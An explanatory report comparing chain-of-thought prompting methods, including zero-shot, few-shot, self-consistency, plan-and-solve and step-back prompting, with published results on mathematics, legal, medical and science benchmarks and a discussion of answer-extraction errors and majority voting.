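# Chain-of-thought prompting methods compared on legal, financial and scientific tasks

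## What are the five prompting methods, and which tasks are they tested on?

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write out its reasoning before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the name in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* and tested the technique on school arithmetic, commonsense questions and small symbol puzzles. This report covers five methods. Zero-shot chain of thought asks for the reasoning, few-shot chain of thought shows examples of it, and self-consistency runs the model several times and takes the most common answer. Plan-and-solve asks for a plan before the solution, and step-back prompting asks for the general principle behind the question. The methods change only the prompt or the number of times the model runs, so a law firm or a laboratory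 can try them without training anything. Even if they help with school arithmetic, they may not help with legal or scientific work.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a word. The model starts from the user's text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then adds one token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the reply is complete. Each reasoning step in a reply therefore becomes part of the input for everything that comes after it.

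The next token can be chosen by greedy decoding or by sampling. Suppose a reply so far reads "the pressure falls to a", and the model gives "quarter" a probability of 70%, "half" 20% and "eighth" 10%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "quarter". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so about one reply in five would continue with "half". A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading token. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.7, the value that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used with OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, the three probabilities become roughly 81%, 14% and 5%. As the temperature approaches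 0, the leading token's probability approaches 100%, so researchers write "temperature 0" to mean greedy decoding. Most comparisons of prompts use it, because a rerun should then give the same reply and any change in the score should come from the prompt.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A "7B" model has seven billion of them. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and well-known families include Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines "open-weight" more strictly: developers must provide the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to obtain the model's probabilities for any input. A closed model takes in text and returns text, and outsiders cannot see whether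 other software edits the prompt or the reply. A researcher who has the weights can keep the model fixed while testing different prompts.

A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups and sends each token through only a few of the groups, so only some parameters, called the active parameters, are used for each token (*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, 2026). *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026), which compares nine models on legal tests, includes a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B activates about 5.1 billion of its 120 billion. Whether such a model counts as small depends on whether one means its total parameters, which largely determine how much memory it needs, or its active parameters,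 which largely determine how much computing each token takes.

Models also differ in their training. The first stage teaches a model to continue text, so a model with no further training may follow a question with another question. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on requests and suitable replies. Zero-shot methods depend heavily on this further training because they consist only of an instruction.

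A reasoning model has learned in training to write a long chain of thought without being asked, usually between special markers that separate the reasoning from the answer. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 28 scientific disciplines, covers these models along with work that applies chain-of-thought prompts to ordinary models. Including both is sensible in a survey of uses, but a test of prompts has to separate them. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) does this, reporting eight setups in which only the prompt calls for reasoning separately from four in which the model reasons anyway. The distinction is getting harder to draw because some models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, and users can no longer switch it off in the current flagship models of three leading developers, according to *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language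 models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026).

### One physics question, six prompts

A high-school physics question shows how the prompts differ. Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2023) use it in *Take a Step Back* to illustrate step-back prompting. The task is to find what happens to the pressure of an ideal gas when its temperature doubles and its volume grows eightfold. An ideal gas obeys P = nRT/V, where P is the pressure, n the amount of gas, R a constant, T the absolute temperature and V the volume. Since n and R don't change, the new pressure is nR(2T)/(8V), a quarter of the old pressure. Two easy mistakes are multiplying by both factors, which gives a sixteenfold rise, and inverting the fraction, which gives a fourfold rise.

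| Method | What accompanies the gas question | What a good reply contains |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | A request for the final answer alone | "It falls to a quarter." |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | "Let's think step by step." | The gas law, the two changes, the fraction 2/8, then the answer |
| Few-shot chain of thought | Other physics problems with written solutions, placed before the question | Working in the style of the examples, then the answer |
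| Self-consistency | A chain-of-thought prompt, run several times with sampling | Several separate solutions; if they end in 1/4, 1/4, 16, 1/4 and 4, the result is 1/4 |
| Plan-and-solve | An instruction to make a plan and then carry it out | A plan (write the law before and after, divide one by the other), then the calculation |
| Step-back prompting | First a request for the principles involved; then the question again, together with those principles | First the ideal gas law, then a solution that applies it |

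The direct answer is the baseline for the other five methods. Ariel and colleagues ask for it with the prompt "Give only the final answer, without any working." A model can ignore this request, so they also use a forced version, in which they write the opening of the answer themselves and stop the model after at most 16 more tokens.

A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples. The sentence in the table comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* by Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), who run the model twice. The first run produces the reasoning. The second run receives the question, that reasoning and an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". Other researchers write longer instructions. For his legal tests, Vaddi tells the model to identify the key legal concepts, relate them to the question, consider the relevant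 principles and only then answer, which borrows a little from step-back prompting.

Each example in a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt contains a question, a chain of thought and an answer. Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand and used them for all but one of their arithmetic tests. For a specialist subject, the main extra work is finding or writing examples whose reasoning is sound by that subject's standards.

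Self-consistency uses a chain-of-thought prompt but samples several replies instead of using greedy decoding. A program extracts the final answer from each reply, ignoring the reasoning, and returns the most common one. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 replies per question, while *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science, suggests 5 or 10. Voting requires answers that a program can recognise as the same, such as letters or numbers, whereas two essays rarely match.

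In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) begin their plan-and-solve instruction with "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem" and then ask the model to carry out the plan step by step. Their longer version, PS+, adds requests to extract the relevant variables and their numbers and to calculate intermediate results. Preet and colleagues use a much shorter prompt under the same name ("Gather information, devise a plan, answer step by step"), so two tests of plan-and-solve may not use the same prompt.

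In step-back prompting, the user asks the model for the relevant principle in one request and for the solution in another. Outside physics, a broader question can take the place of the principle. For example, to find out which school a person attended in the autumn of 1954, Zheng and colleagues have the model first ask about her whole education. Their prompts include a solved example, so the original method is few-shot, but the idea works equally well as an instruction without examples.

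### Two prompts called "few-shot"

The term "few-shot" can be confusing in this literature because it covers two kinds of prompt. An "answer-only few-shot" prompt opens with a few example questions and their answers, while a "few-shot chain of thought" prompt also includes written reasoning in each example. For the gas question, an answer-only example might be a problem about the force needed to accelerate a 2 kg mass at 3 metres per second squared, followed by "6 newtons". The chain-of-thought version would follow the same problem with "Force is mass times acceleration, 2 × 3 = 6, so the answer is 6 newtons."

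Papers use "few-shot" differently. Kojima and colleagues use "few-shot" for prompts whose examples give only answers and "few-shot-CoT" for those whose examples include written reasoning. Vaddi uses "few-shot" for three examples with answers only, and the "five-shot" prompts in Ariel and colleagues also show only answers. In the plan-and-solve paper, Wang and colleagues use "few-shot" only for prompts whose examples include written reasoning. A reader comparing "few-shot" columns across papers could easily attribute an effect of the examples to written reasoning, or the reverse.

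Even careful labels may not show whether a prompt includes a chain of thought. Zheng and colleagues list "1-shot" and "CoT 1-shot" as different baselines, but the physics example in their ordinary one-shot prompt is effectively a chain of thought, because it states a formula, substitutes the values and then gives the answer. It is safest to check the examples themselves.

### What makes a task domain-specific

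A task is domain-specific if it takes specialist knowledge, specialist rules of inference, or both. The gas question takes specialist knowledge but not specialist rules, since anyone who knows the gas law can finish with school algebra. Researchers first developed these methods on word problems like those about tennis balls or stamps, which need no specialist knowledge or rules.

Law supplies the clearest cases of specialist inference. A lawyer reading a judgment must separate the holding, which decides the case and can bind later courts, from remarks made in passing, and knowing many facts about the case is not enough to do this. In human rights law, a complaint about freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention goes through a set order of questions, including whether the state interfered, whether the interference had a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and whether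 it was necessary in a democratic society. An answer can reach the right verdict and still be bad legal reasoning because it skipped one of these questions. Finance tends to mix specialist knowledge and inference, since an analyst has to know what an operating margin is and also which line of the accounts belongs in the formula.

Step-back prompting, like any instruction, can bring out a gas law only if the model learned it in training. Developers sometimes address missing knowledge by training a model for one field, such as Fin-R1 for finance or AstroSage-70B for astronomy, both of which appear in the survey by Ferdinan and colleagues.

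### The kinds of test

Exam-style multiple choice is the most common format. The ten question sets in Preet and colleagues cover subjects including physics, medicine, mathematics, industrial sensors and graduate-level science, with two to ten options per question. Random guessing would score 50% with two options and 10% with ten, so raw scores from different sets are not directly comparable. CaseHOLD uses the same format for law, hiding a citation in a court opinion and offering five candidate holdings.

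In the financial-report task, the model gets a passage or table from a company's accounts and must calculate a number. For example, it might be asked how the operating margin changed when operating income rose from 30 million on revenue of 200 million to 45 million on revenue of 250 million. The model must find the four figures, divide twice to get margins of 15% and 18%, and subtract to get a rise of 3 percentage points. An error in the year, unit or arithmetic makes the answer wrong.

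In the ContractNLI test, one of three in Vaddi, the model reads a contract clause and a statement about it, then decides whether the clause supports the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. For example, a clause that orders the recipient to destroy all copies contradicts the statement that the recipient may keep one. Another of Vaddi's tests allows several labels at once. The model decides which of 11 articles of the European Convention a state violated, if any. There are 2,048 (2^11) possible combinations, and only the exact set counts as correct.

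Tasks with open written answers are the closest to professional work and the hardest to grade. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), models assess cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and a second language model grades their answers. The study uses three kinds of prompt. The first lets the model choose its own method, the second gives it a legal expert's reasoning strategy for Article 10, and the third gives it the Court's own guide to that article and asks it to derive a strategy from the guide and then apply it. The grading model can make mistakes, which affect the scores.

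For the other formats, a program marks the replies, using a rule to find the final answer in the model's text, a step called answer extraction. A rule might take the last capital letter in a reply, or the number after "the answer is". For the gas question, it would have to treat "a quarter" and "0.25 P" as the same answer. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. A method's gain is its accuracy minus the accuracy of the direct answer on the same questions, in percentage points. If a method raises accuracy from 40% to 50%, the gain is 10 percentage points, or 50 more correct answers on a test of 500 questions, even though the number of correct answers has grown by 25%. A negative gain means the model did better without the method.

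## Do worked examples still beat a simple request to reason step by step?

In 2022, worked examples beat a simple request to reason step by step by 8 to 14 percentage points on school mathematics. With most instruction-tuned models released since 2024, the simple request scores as well or better. Part of the earlier gap arose because test programs misread the replies to that request. The studies that found this change used only mathematics questions, so it is less certain that the result holds for legal or scientific work.

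### How the two prompts work

A few-shot chain-of-thought prompt is a single text that gives worked examples and then a new question with its answer left blank. Wei and colleagues ended the working in every example with a sentence that begins "The answer is". In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The working says that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and 5 + 6 = 11, then ends with "The answer is 11." Language models tend to continue the pattern of a text, so the model writes its own working and ends with the same kind of sentence, which lets the test program find the number.

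The published improvements are relative to a few-shot prompt with the same questions and only their answers. They therefore measure what the written reasoning adds to a set of examples, and are smaller than the gain over a direct answer.

The quality of the examples can matter a great deal. Three of the paper's authors each wrote reasoning for the same questions, and all three sets beat the baseline by a wide margin on the arithmetic tests, as did worked solutions by crowd workers with no background in machine learning. On a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone, one author's examples scored 99.6% and another's 71.4%, against 50% for the baseline. Two authors could not write examples that worked for reversing a list of five items, but a third wrote some that led the model to solve the task perfectly.

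The zero-shot method of Kojima and colleagues runs the model twice. The first prompt begins the answer with "Let's think step by step", and the model continues from there. The second prompt ends with an unfinished sentence that depends on the type of question, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" for a numerical question. A program then takes the first capital letter or the first number from the model's output, so it would read "probably 375 and 376" as 375.

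The method includes a second run because the prompt gives the model no closing sentence to copy. The reasoning could end in any form, so without the second run the program would have to guess which number was the answer.

### The results of 2022

Most of the early evidence comes from GSM8K, a set of school word problems that usually take three or four steps. Its test set has 1,319 questions. MultiArith is an easier set of the same kind. Kojima and colleagues ran all four prompts on text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and used Wei and colleagues' eight examples in the few-shot prompts. For Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, they took the two few-shot results from Wei and colleagues' paper.

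| Prompt | GPT-3, GSM8K | GPT-3, MultiArith | PaLM 540B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 10.4% | 17.7% | 12.5% |
| Answer-only few-shot, 8 examples | 15.6% | 33.8% | 17.9% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 40.7% | 78.7% | 43.0% |
| Few-shot chain of thought, 8 examples | 48.7% | 93.0% | 56.9% |

The best-known result of Wei and colleagues is PaLM's rise from 17.9% to 56.9% with worked examples, or to 58.6% if a calculator program redoes the model's arithmetic. Kojima and colleagues give 58.1% instead of 56.9% in their introduction, but their own results and the final version of the original paper both have 56.9%. Compared with asking for the answer directly, without examples, worked examples raised PaLM's score by 44.4 points and the simple request raised it by 30.5 points.

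Worked examples beat the step-by-step request by 8 points on GSM8K with GPT-3 and by about 14 in the other two columns. Most of that lead depended on having enough examples. With only two, GPT-3 scored 41.3% on GSM8K, barely more than with the request alone. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt with eight examples raised the score to 51.5%.

Small models gained nothing from worked examples at that time. The examples lowered the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score on GSM8K from 4.9% to 4.1%, while they raised the 62-billion version's from 9.6% to 29.9%. That finding is now out of date, and ordinary 7-billion-parameter models from 2024 score above 85% on the same test, as the results below show.

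Wei and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning itself improved accuracy. They changed the examples so that the model wrote only a row of dots, as long as the equation it needed, before its answer. This allowed the same extra computation without words, but accuracy stayed near the baseline, as it did when the reasoning came after the answer. Writing only an equation helped on one-step and two-step problems but did little on GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is the hard part.

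In a test by Kojima and colleagues, worked examples with the right answer format helped GPT-3 even when their content was irrelevant. Examples from a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge raised its accuracy on multiple-choice algebra questions from 22.4% to 31.9%. With the same examples, it reached only 27.0% on MultiArith, which asks for a number, compared with 78.7% with the simple request.

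The second hint comes from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Two comparisons used the same model and questions and differed only in the closing phrase, which prompts the model for its final answer. With one phrase, the direct answer scored 12.7% and zero-shot chain of thought 54.8%, an apparent gain of 42 points. With the phrase "The answer is", the direct answer scored 54.3% and zero-shot chain of thought 52.3%, a loss of 2 points.

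The wording of the request also mattered. On MultiArith, "Let's think" scored 57.5%, about 21 points below "Let's think step by step", and irrelevant phrases such as "Abrakadabra!" did no better than asking for the answer directly.

### A scoring error that favoured examples

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) made the comparison again with newer open-weight models. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion) and Ministral-8B. The questions came from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of 5,000 high-school competition problems. Every prompt, with or without examples, asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command.

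One study found that two widely used test programs, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, ignored the boxed answer on GSM8K and took the last number in the reply. In one case the model correctly boxed 6, but the program recorded 12. A model given eight examples tends to stop right after its answer, so the last number is usually that answer. Without examples, it is more likely to add a closing remark that contains another number. The rule therefore penalised zero-shot replies for their layout.

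When Cheng and colleagues scored the number in the box instead, zero-shot chain of thought moved from behind few-shot to ahead of every other setting on GSM8K. They corrected only the zero-shot scores in that comparison, so their later experiments, which used the corrected scoring throughout, are better evidence. In these, they chose eight examples for each question in seven ways, from random selection to methods that favour similar, varied or complex examples. Few-shot prompts did no better than the simple request in most combinations of model and test.

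Changing the number of examples made little difference. For Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, few of the prompts with worked examples beat zero-shot prompting on GSM8K, and those that did gained about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly three of the 1,319 questions. On the harder MATH problems, nearly every prompt with examples scored lower than zero-shot.

### What the examples were doing

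Cheng and colleagues tested which parts of an example mattered by blanking them out in stages, using the old scoring rule. They first replaced each example's question with "xxx", then the question and the working, and finally everything, including the closing words "So the answer is". Accuracy dropped at each stage, ending at the uncorrected zero-shot level. The closing words alone still helped somewhat. Since the old rule rewarded replies that ended in the right place, these results suggest that the examples mostly showed the model how to end its reply.

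Examples with solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, beat the ordinary examples. In a few cases they also beat the simple request, for instance with Qwen2.5-72B on MATH. But replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX", or shuffling all the words, barely reduced accuracy in most settings. Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better with the damaged text.

On GSM8K, eight worked examples changed many of Llama-3.1-8B's answers but barely changed its accuracy. The model made 183 mistakes without the examples and 182 with them, and only 91 of the mistakes were on the same questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples, citing low attention scores (the weights that a model gives to earlier parts of its input) on that part of the prompt. "Ignore" is probably too strong, because a model that ignored the examples would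 have made nearly the same mistakes both times.

### Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters

A second study, *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026), separated scoring from reasoning more carefully. It tested Mathstral-7B, which Mistral trained for mathematics, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It used only GSM8K, chose between 1 and 16 examples at random, and averaged the results over ten runs.

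They scored the same solutions in two ways. First, they used a fixed rule that looked for the number after "####", the marker used in GSM8K's own solutions. Second, they asked the model to restate its final answer as a single number, much like the second run in Kojima and colleagues. With one example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.0% under the rule and 86.9% when asked for the number. The rule found no valid answer in 96.5% of the replies.

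As the number of examples grew from 1 to 16, Qwen's score under the rule rose from 3.0% to 81.1%, while its score in the other column fell from 86.9% to 84.5%. The examples had therefore taught the model only to write the marker and had not improved its arithmetic.

The table gives the best result for each kind of example, across all example counts and methods of extracting the answer. This favors the few-shot prompts, since each had many attempts and each zero-shot prompt had only one.

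| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Few-shot chain of thought, examples from GSM8K | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Few-shot chain of thought, the model's own solutions as examples | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

The models scored higher with a simple request to reason step by step than with worked examples from GSM8K, by 11.9 points for Mathstral, 3.3 for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama. The Qwen gap is based on the paper's results table, which lists Qwen's best score with those examples as 87.6%. The paper's text gives 83.4%, which would make the gap larger.

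The first row of the table differs from a direct-answer baseline because these models often write out reasoning when given only a question. Mathstral and Qwen do this well enough that asking them to reason step by step added only 2.3 points to each score. Llama gained 14.1 points. Pushkin and colleagues show one of Llama's replies to a bare question about mixing two drinks. It opens with a wrong answer, reaches the right one partway through the working, then abandons it. Asking the model to reason first prevents it from committing to an answer in the opening line.

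They explain this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. An example shows a model how to reason, but the model also has to adopt someone else's style and layout. If it already knows how to reason about the problem, it gets the distraction without the benefit. In support of this, Qwen's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 82.8% when they added instructions about answer format to a prompt with four examples, even though the model could restate its answer afterwards in both cases.

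Mathstral's loss of about ten points also counts against the idea that strong models ignore examples. The loss is easier to explain if the model followed the examples and did worse as a result. Published scores can therefore be too low. Mistral reported 77.1% for Mathstral on GSM8K, nine points below what the model scores with one added sentence.

### Models that examples still help

Weaker and older models still benefit from worked examples. With the scoring corrected, Cheng and colleagues found clear improvements for Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and the first Qwen-7B. Slightly stronger models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, did best without examples. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to whether a model needs examples, since a 2024 model with 1.5 billion parameters needed none and a 2023 model with 7 billion did. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models were trained on so much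 step-by-step reasoning that a few more examples add nothing. *FewMMBench* (2026) shows a similar pattern in models that take images as well as text, where instruction-tuned models gained little or nothing from examples, while some models without instruction tuning gained more than ten points.

Examples in a model's own style can also help. Pushkin and colleagues had each model solve GSM8K's 7,500 training questions and kept only the solutions with correct answers. With these as examples, Llama scored 3.0 points higher than with the simple request and Qwen 0.7 points higher, but Mathstral scored 0.6 points lower. The best examples were solutions the model had written after "Let's think step by step". Nobody has to write out the reasoning, but the method requires questions with known answers, which a specialist team may have in old exam papers or closed cases.

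Reasoning models are the main exception to the trend. Researchers at DeepSeek warned that worked examples might harm them. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, tested this with six mathematics tests on five smaller models, of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Five worked examples beat a simple request to reason step by step (zero-shot chain of thought) in 23 of the 30 combinations of model and test. On the AIME, a competition test with 30 questions, the 32-billion model answered 13 correctly with examples (43.3%) and 4 with the simple request (13.3%).

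The examples seem to have worked by curbing excessive reasoning. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 414 phrases of reconsideration, such as "Wait", per question without examples and fewer than three with them. However, the scores without examples are suspiciously low. The 7-billion-parameter model got only 35.7% on GSM8K from the bare question, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B got 88.6% in the later study. Some of the improvement may have come from fixing replies that never reached a readable answer. Ge and colleagues also found that one example worked better than several, which suggests that examples help a reasoning model more by showing the length and layout of a response than by teaching it how to solve the problem.

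### Whether this carries over to specialist work

Both studies that found the reversal used only mathematics, which Cheng and colleagues list as a limitation of their work. Worked examples may help least in school mathematics, because models have been trained on it so heavily. A legal example could show the order of questions under Article 10, and a financial example could show which line of the accounts belongs in a ratio. Models may have had less training on these steps, so examples might help more in specialist work, but neither study tested this.

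The closest test is in medicine. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested open-weight models from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma families and several closed models on about 2,000 questions from medical licensing exams and a clinical question bank. For each question, they used the four most similar training questions as examples. The examples raised accuracy slightly, and somewhat more when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. But they showed only questions and answers, and the models had to reply with a single token, so they could not write out any reasoning. The study therefore provides little evidence about few-shot chain of thought.

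Answer-only examples have done worse in law. In *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), they lowered accuracy for four of seven models that sorted Ukrainian court documents by case type. In *LAMUS* (2026), they lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on sentences from US judgments by 12 to 17%. Whether such examples appear to help or hurt can depend on the baseline. Ariel and colleagues found that five answer-only examples lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.67 points or raised it by 2.87, depending on how they obtained the direct answer.

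A specialist can also describe the procedure in words instead of demonstrating it. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, calculated how many examples a description can replace. In their setting, the task is a hidden numerical rule with several unknown coefficients, the examples are pairs of inputs and slightly noisy outputs, and the description estimates the coefficients with a stated precision. For a rule with five coefficients, a very precise description that is certain to be about the right task is worth about 106 examples to an ideal predictor. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it describes a different task, it is worth fewer than five until some examples show whether it applies.

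Nguyen and colleagues gave such descriptions to real language models. When the models had to answer immediately, they made far too little use of the precise descriptions, but with reasoning switched on, most came close to the ideal predictor's error. These were artificial number problems, and a lawyer's instructions have no stated precision. Still, the calculation suggests pairing a detailed description of the procedure with a request to reason, and adding an example or two where the description might not fit the case.

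## What does sampling several answers and taking a vote add?

In 2022, voting over 40 sampled replies raised the scores of the two strongest models on GSM8K by about 18 percentage points over a single chain of thought. For the open-weight reasoning models of 2025, voting adds only 1 to 8 points on graduate-level science questions, even with 80 or more replies. Voting corrects mistakes that differ from reply to reply, but it can't correct a mistake that most replies share, as they usually do when the mistake is a wrong legal rule or a misremembered formula.

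### From several replies to one answer

In self-consistency, as Wang and colleagues define it, the model writes n replies to the same prompt, each without seeing the others. If aᵢ is the final answer in reply i, the vote returns the answer â:

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

The term 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if reply i ends in the answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a. The argmax is the answer with the most votes. Each reply gets one vote, regardless of the quality of its reasoning.

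An example from the self-consistency paper shows why voting can beat greedy decoding. Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must work out how far he travelled between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. One sampled reply subtracted both distances (60 − 20 − 15 = 25), and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, also getting 25. Suppose the model takes the wrong route 40% of the time and each of the two correct routes 30% of the time. Greedy decoding follows the most probable route and answers 40, while a vote combines the two correct routes, which make up 60% of the samples, and gets 25.

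Voting over direct answers adds almost nothing on a multiple-choice test when the reply is a single letter, because greedy decoding already returns the most probable letter.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each reply independently has a 60% chance of being right. A majority vote over five replies is right if at least three of them are, which happens 68.3% of the time (34.6% for exactly three, 25.9% for four and 7.8% for five). If each reply has only a 40% chance of being right, the vote is right 31.7% of the time, which is worse than a single reply. With 41 replies, the vote is right about 90% of the time in the first case and about 10% in the second.

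When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win a vote even if the model gives it less than half the time. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 111 with a probability of 40%, 1 with 25%, 2 with 20% and 702 with 15%. If 111 is correct, it wins any sufficiently large vote. The table shows the effect of taking five votes in each case, with ties broken at random.

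| Chance that one reply is right | Wrong replies | Chance that five votes are right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | All give the same wrong answer | 68.3% |
| 40% | All give the same wrong answer | 31.7% |
| 40% | Split 25%, 20% and 15% between three answers | 50.5% |
| 40% | Never match each other | 71.5% |

Sampling more answers makes the vote a better estimate of the model's most likely answer, which may be wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, describes accuracy as rising steadily with the number of replies, but this is true only for questions where the most likely answer is correct.

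### Errors that every reply shares

These figures also depend on the assumption that a model has the same chance of being right on every question. For real models, some questions are easy and others are impossible. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly every time and repeats the same wrong answer on each of the other 40, a majority vote over a thousand replies scores 60%, the same as a single reply.

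The replies to one question are sampled separately, but they come from the same model and prompt, so an error the model has learned affects all of them. In England, a claimant generally has six years to sue for breach of contract. A model that has learned a three-year limit will conclude in almost every reply that a claim brought after four years is too late. The wording and the order of steps may vary, but the vote will still be nearly unanimous for the wrong answer. Arithmetic slips are easier to outvote because they tend to produce a different wrong number each time.

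*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls the extreme case a self-consistent error, in which 15 sampled replies all mean the same as the model's greedy answer and that answer is wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) points out that such errors did not become rarer in larger models.

### The results of 2022

Wang and colleagues compared a vote over 40 replies with one greedy reply, using the same worked examples in both prompts. The gains they report are therefore over few-shot chain of thought, not over direct answering. AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra questions, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions.

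| Model | GSM8K | AQuA | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1% → 7.3% | 23.6% → 26.9% | 53.3% → 54.9% | 42.9% → 49.5% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1% → 27.7% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 65.4% → 67.8% | 55.1% → 59.8% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5% → 74.4% | 35.8% → 48.3% | 75.3% → 81.6% | 85.2% → 88.7% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% → 78.0% | 39.8% → 52.0% | 73.4% → 79.8% | 83.6% → 87.5% |

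PaLM scored 12.5% on GSM8K when it answered directly. Worked examples and voting together raised its score by about 62 points, 18 of which came from voting. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, voting improved the three larger models' scores by 3.5 to 4.7 points, much less than on GSM8K. It improved UL2's score by 6.6 points, about twice as much as on GSM8K.

Voting also made up for a loss caused by written reasoning. On RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, PaLM scored 84.8% with answer-only examples and 79.1% with reasoning in the examples. Adding a vote over 40 replies raised the second score to 86.3%. RTE requires a judgement similar to the one in ContractNLI. The comparison with answer-only examples is a little unfair, since that score used only one reply per question.

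Wang and colleagues tested votes of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 replies and suggested starting with 5 or 10, since the first few replies brought most of the improvement. Sampling also mattered. When they shuffled the worked examples 40 times and took one greedy answer for each order, LaMDA reached 19.2% on GSM8K, compared with 27.7% for 40 sampled replies.

### Open-weight models since 2025

Komiyama and colleagues collected at least 80 replies per question from 11 open-weight reasoning models and used them to estimate the result of a vote over an unlimited number of replies. They tested six of the models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics written by experts with doctorates. The 2025 AIME has only 30 questions, so each one accounts for 3.3 percentage points of accuracy.

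| Model | AIME 2025: one reply → unlimited vote | GPQA-Diamond: one reply → unlimited vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8% → 90.0% | 72.0% → 73.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4% → 90.0% | 64.2% → 72.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (14B) | 64.3% → 83.3% | 65.8% → 72.7% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 62.7% → 76.7% | 66.1% → 69.2% |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 74.7% → 80.0% | 67.0% → 70.7% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 60.0% → 73.3% | 58.4% → 62.6% |

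Every model improved on both AIME and GPQA, and all of them improved more on AIME, the mathematics test. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so wrong answers can spread across many more values than on GPQA, which has only three wrong options per question.

Althoubi measured how much wrong answers scatter by calculating the chance that two wrong replies to the same question agree. If six of eight replies are wrong, four giving B and two giving C, the chance is (4×3 + 2×1) / (6×5), or 47%. For Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, the average was 26% on AIME questions and 77% on GPQA-Diamond.

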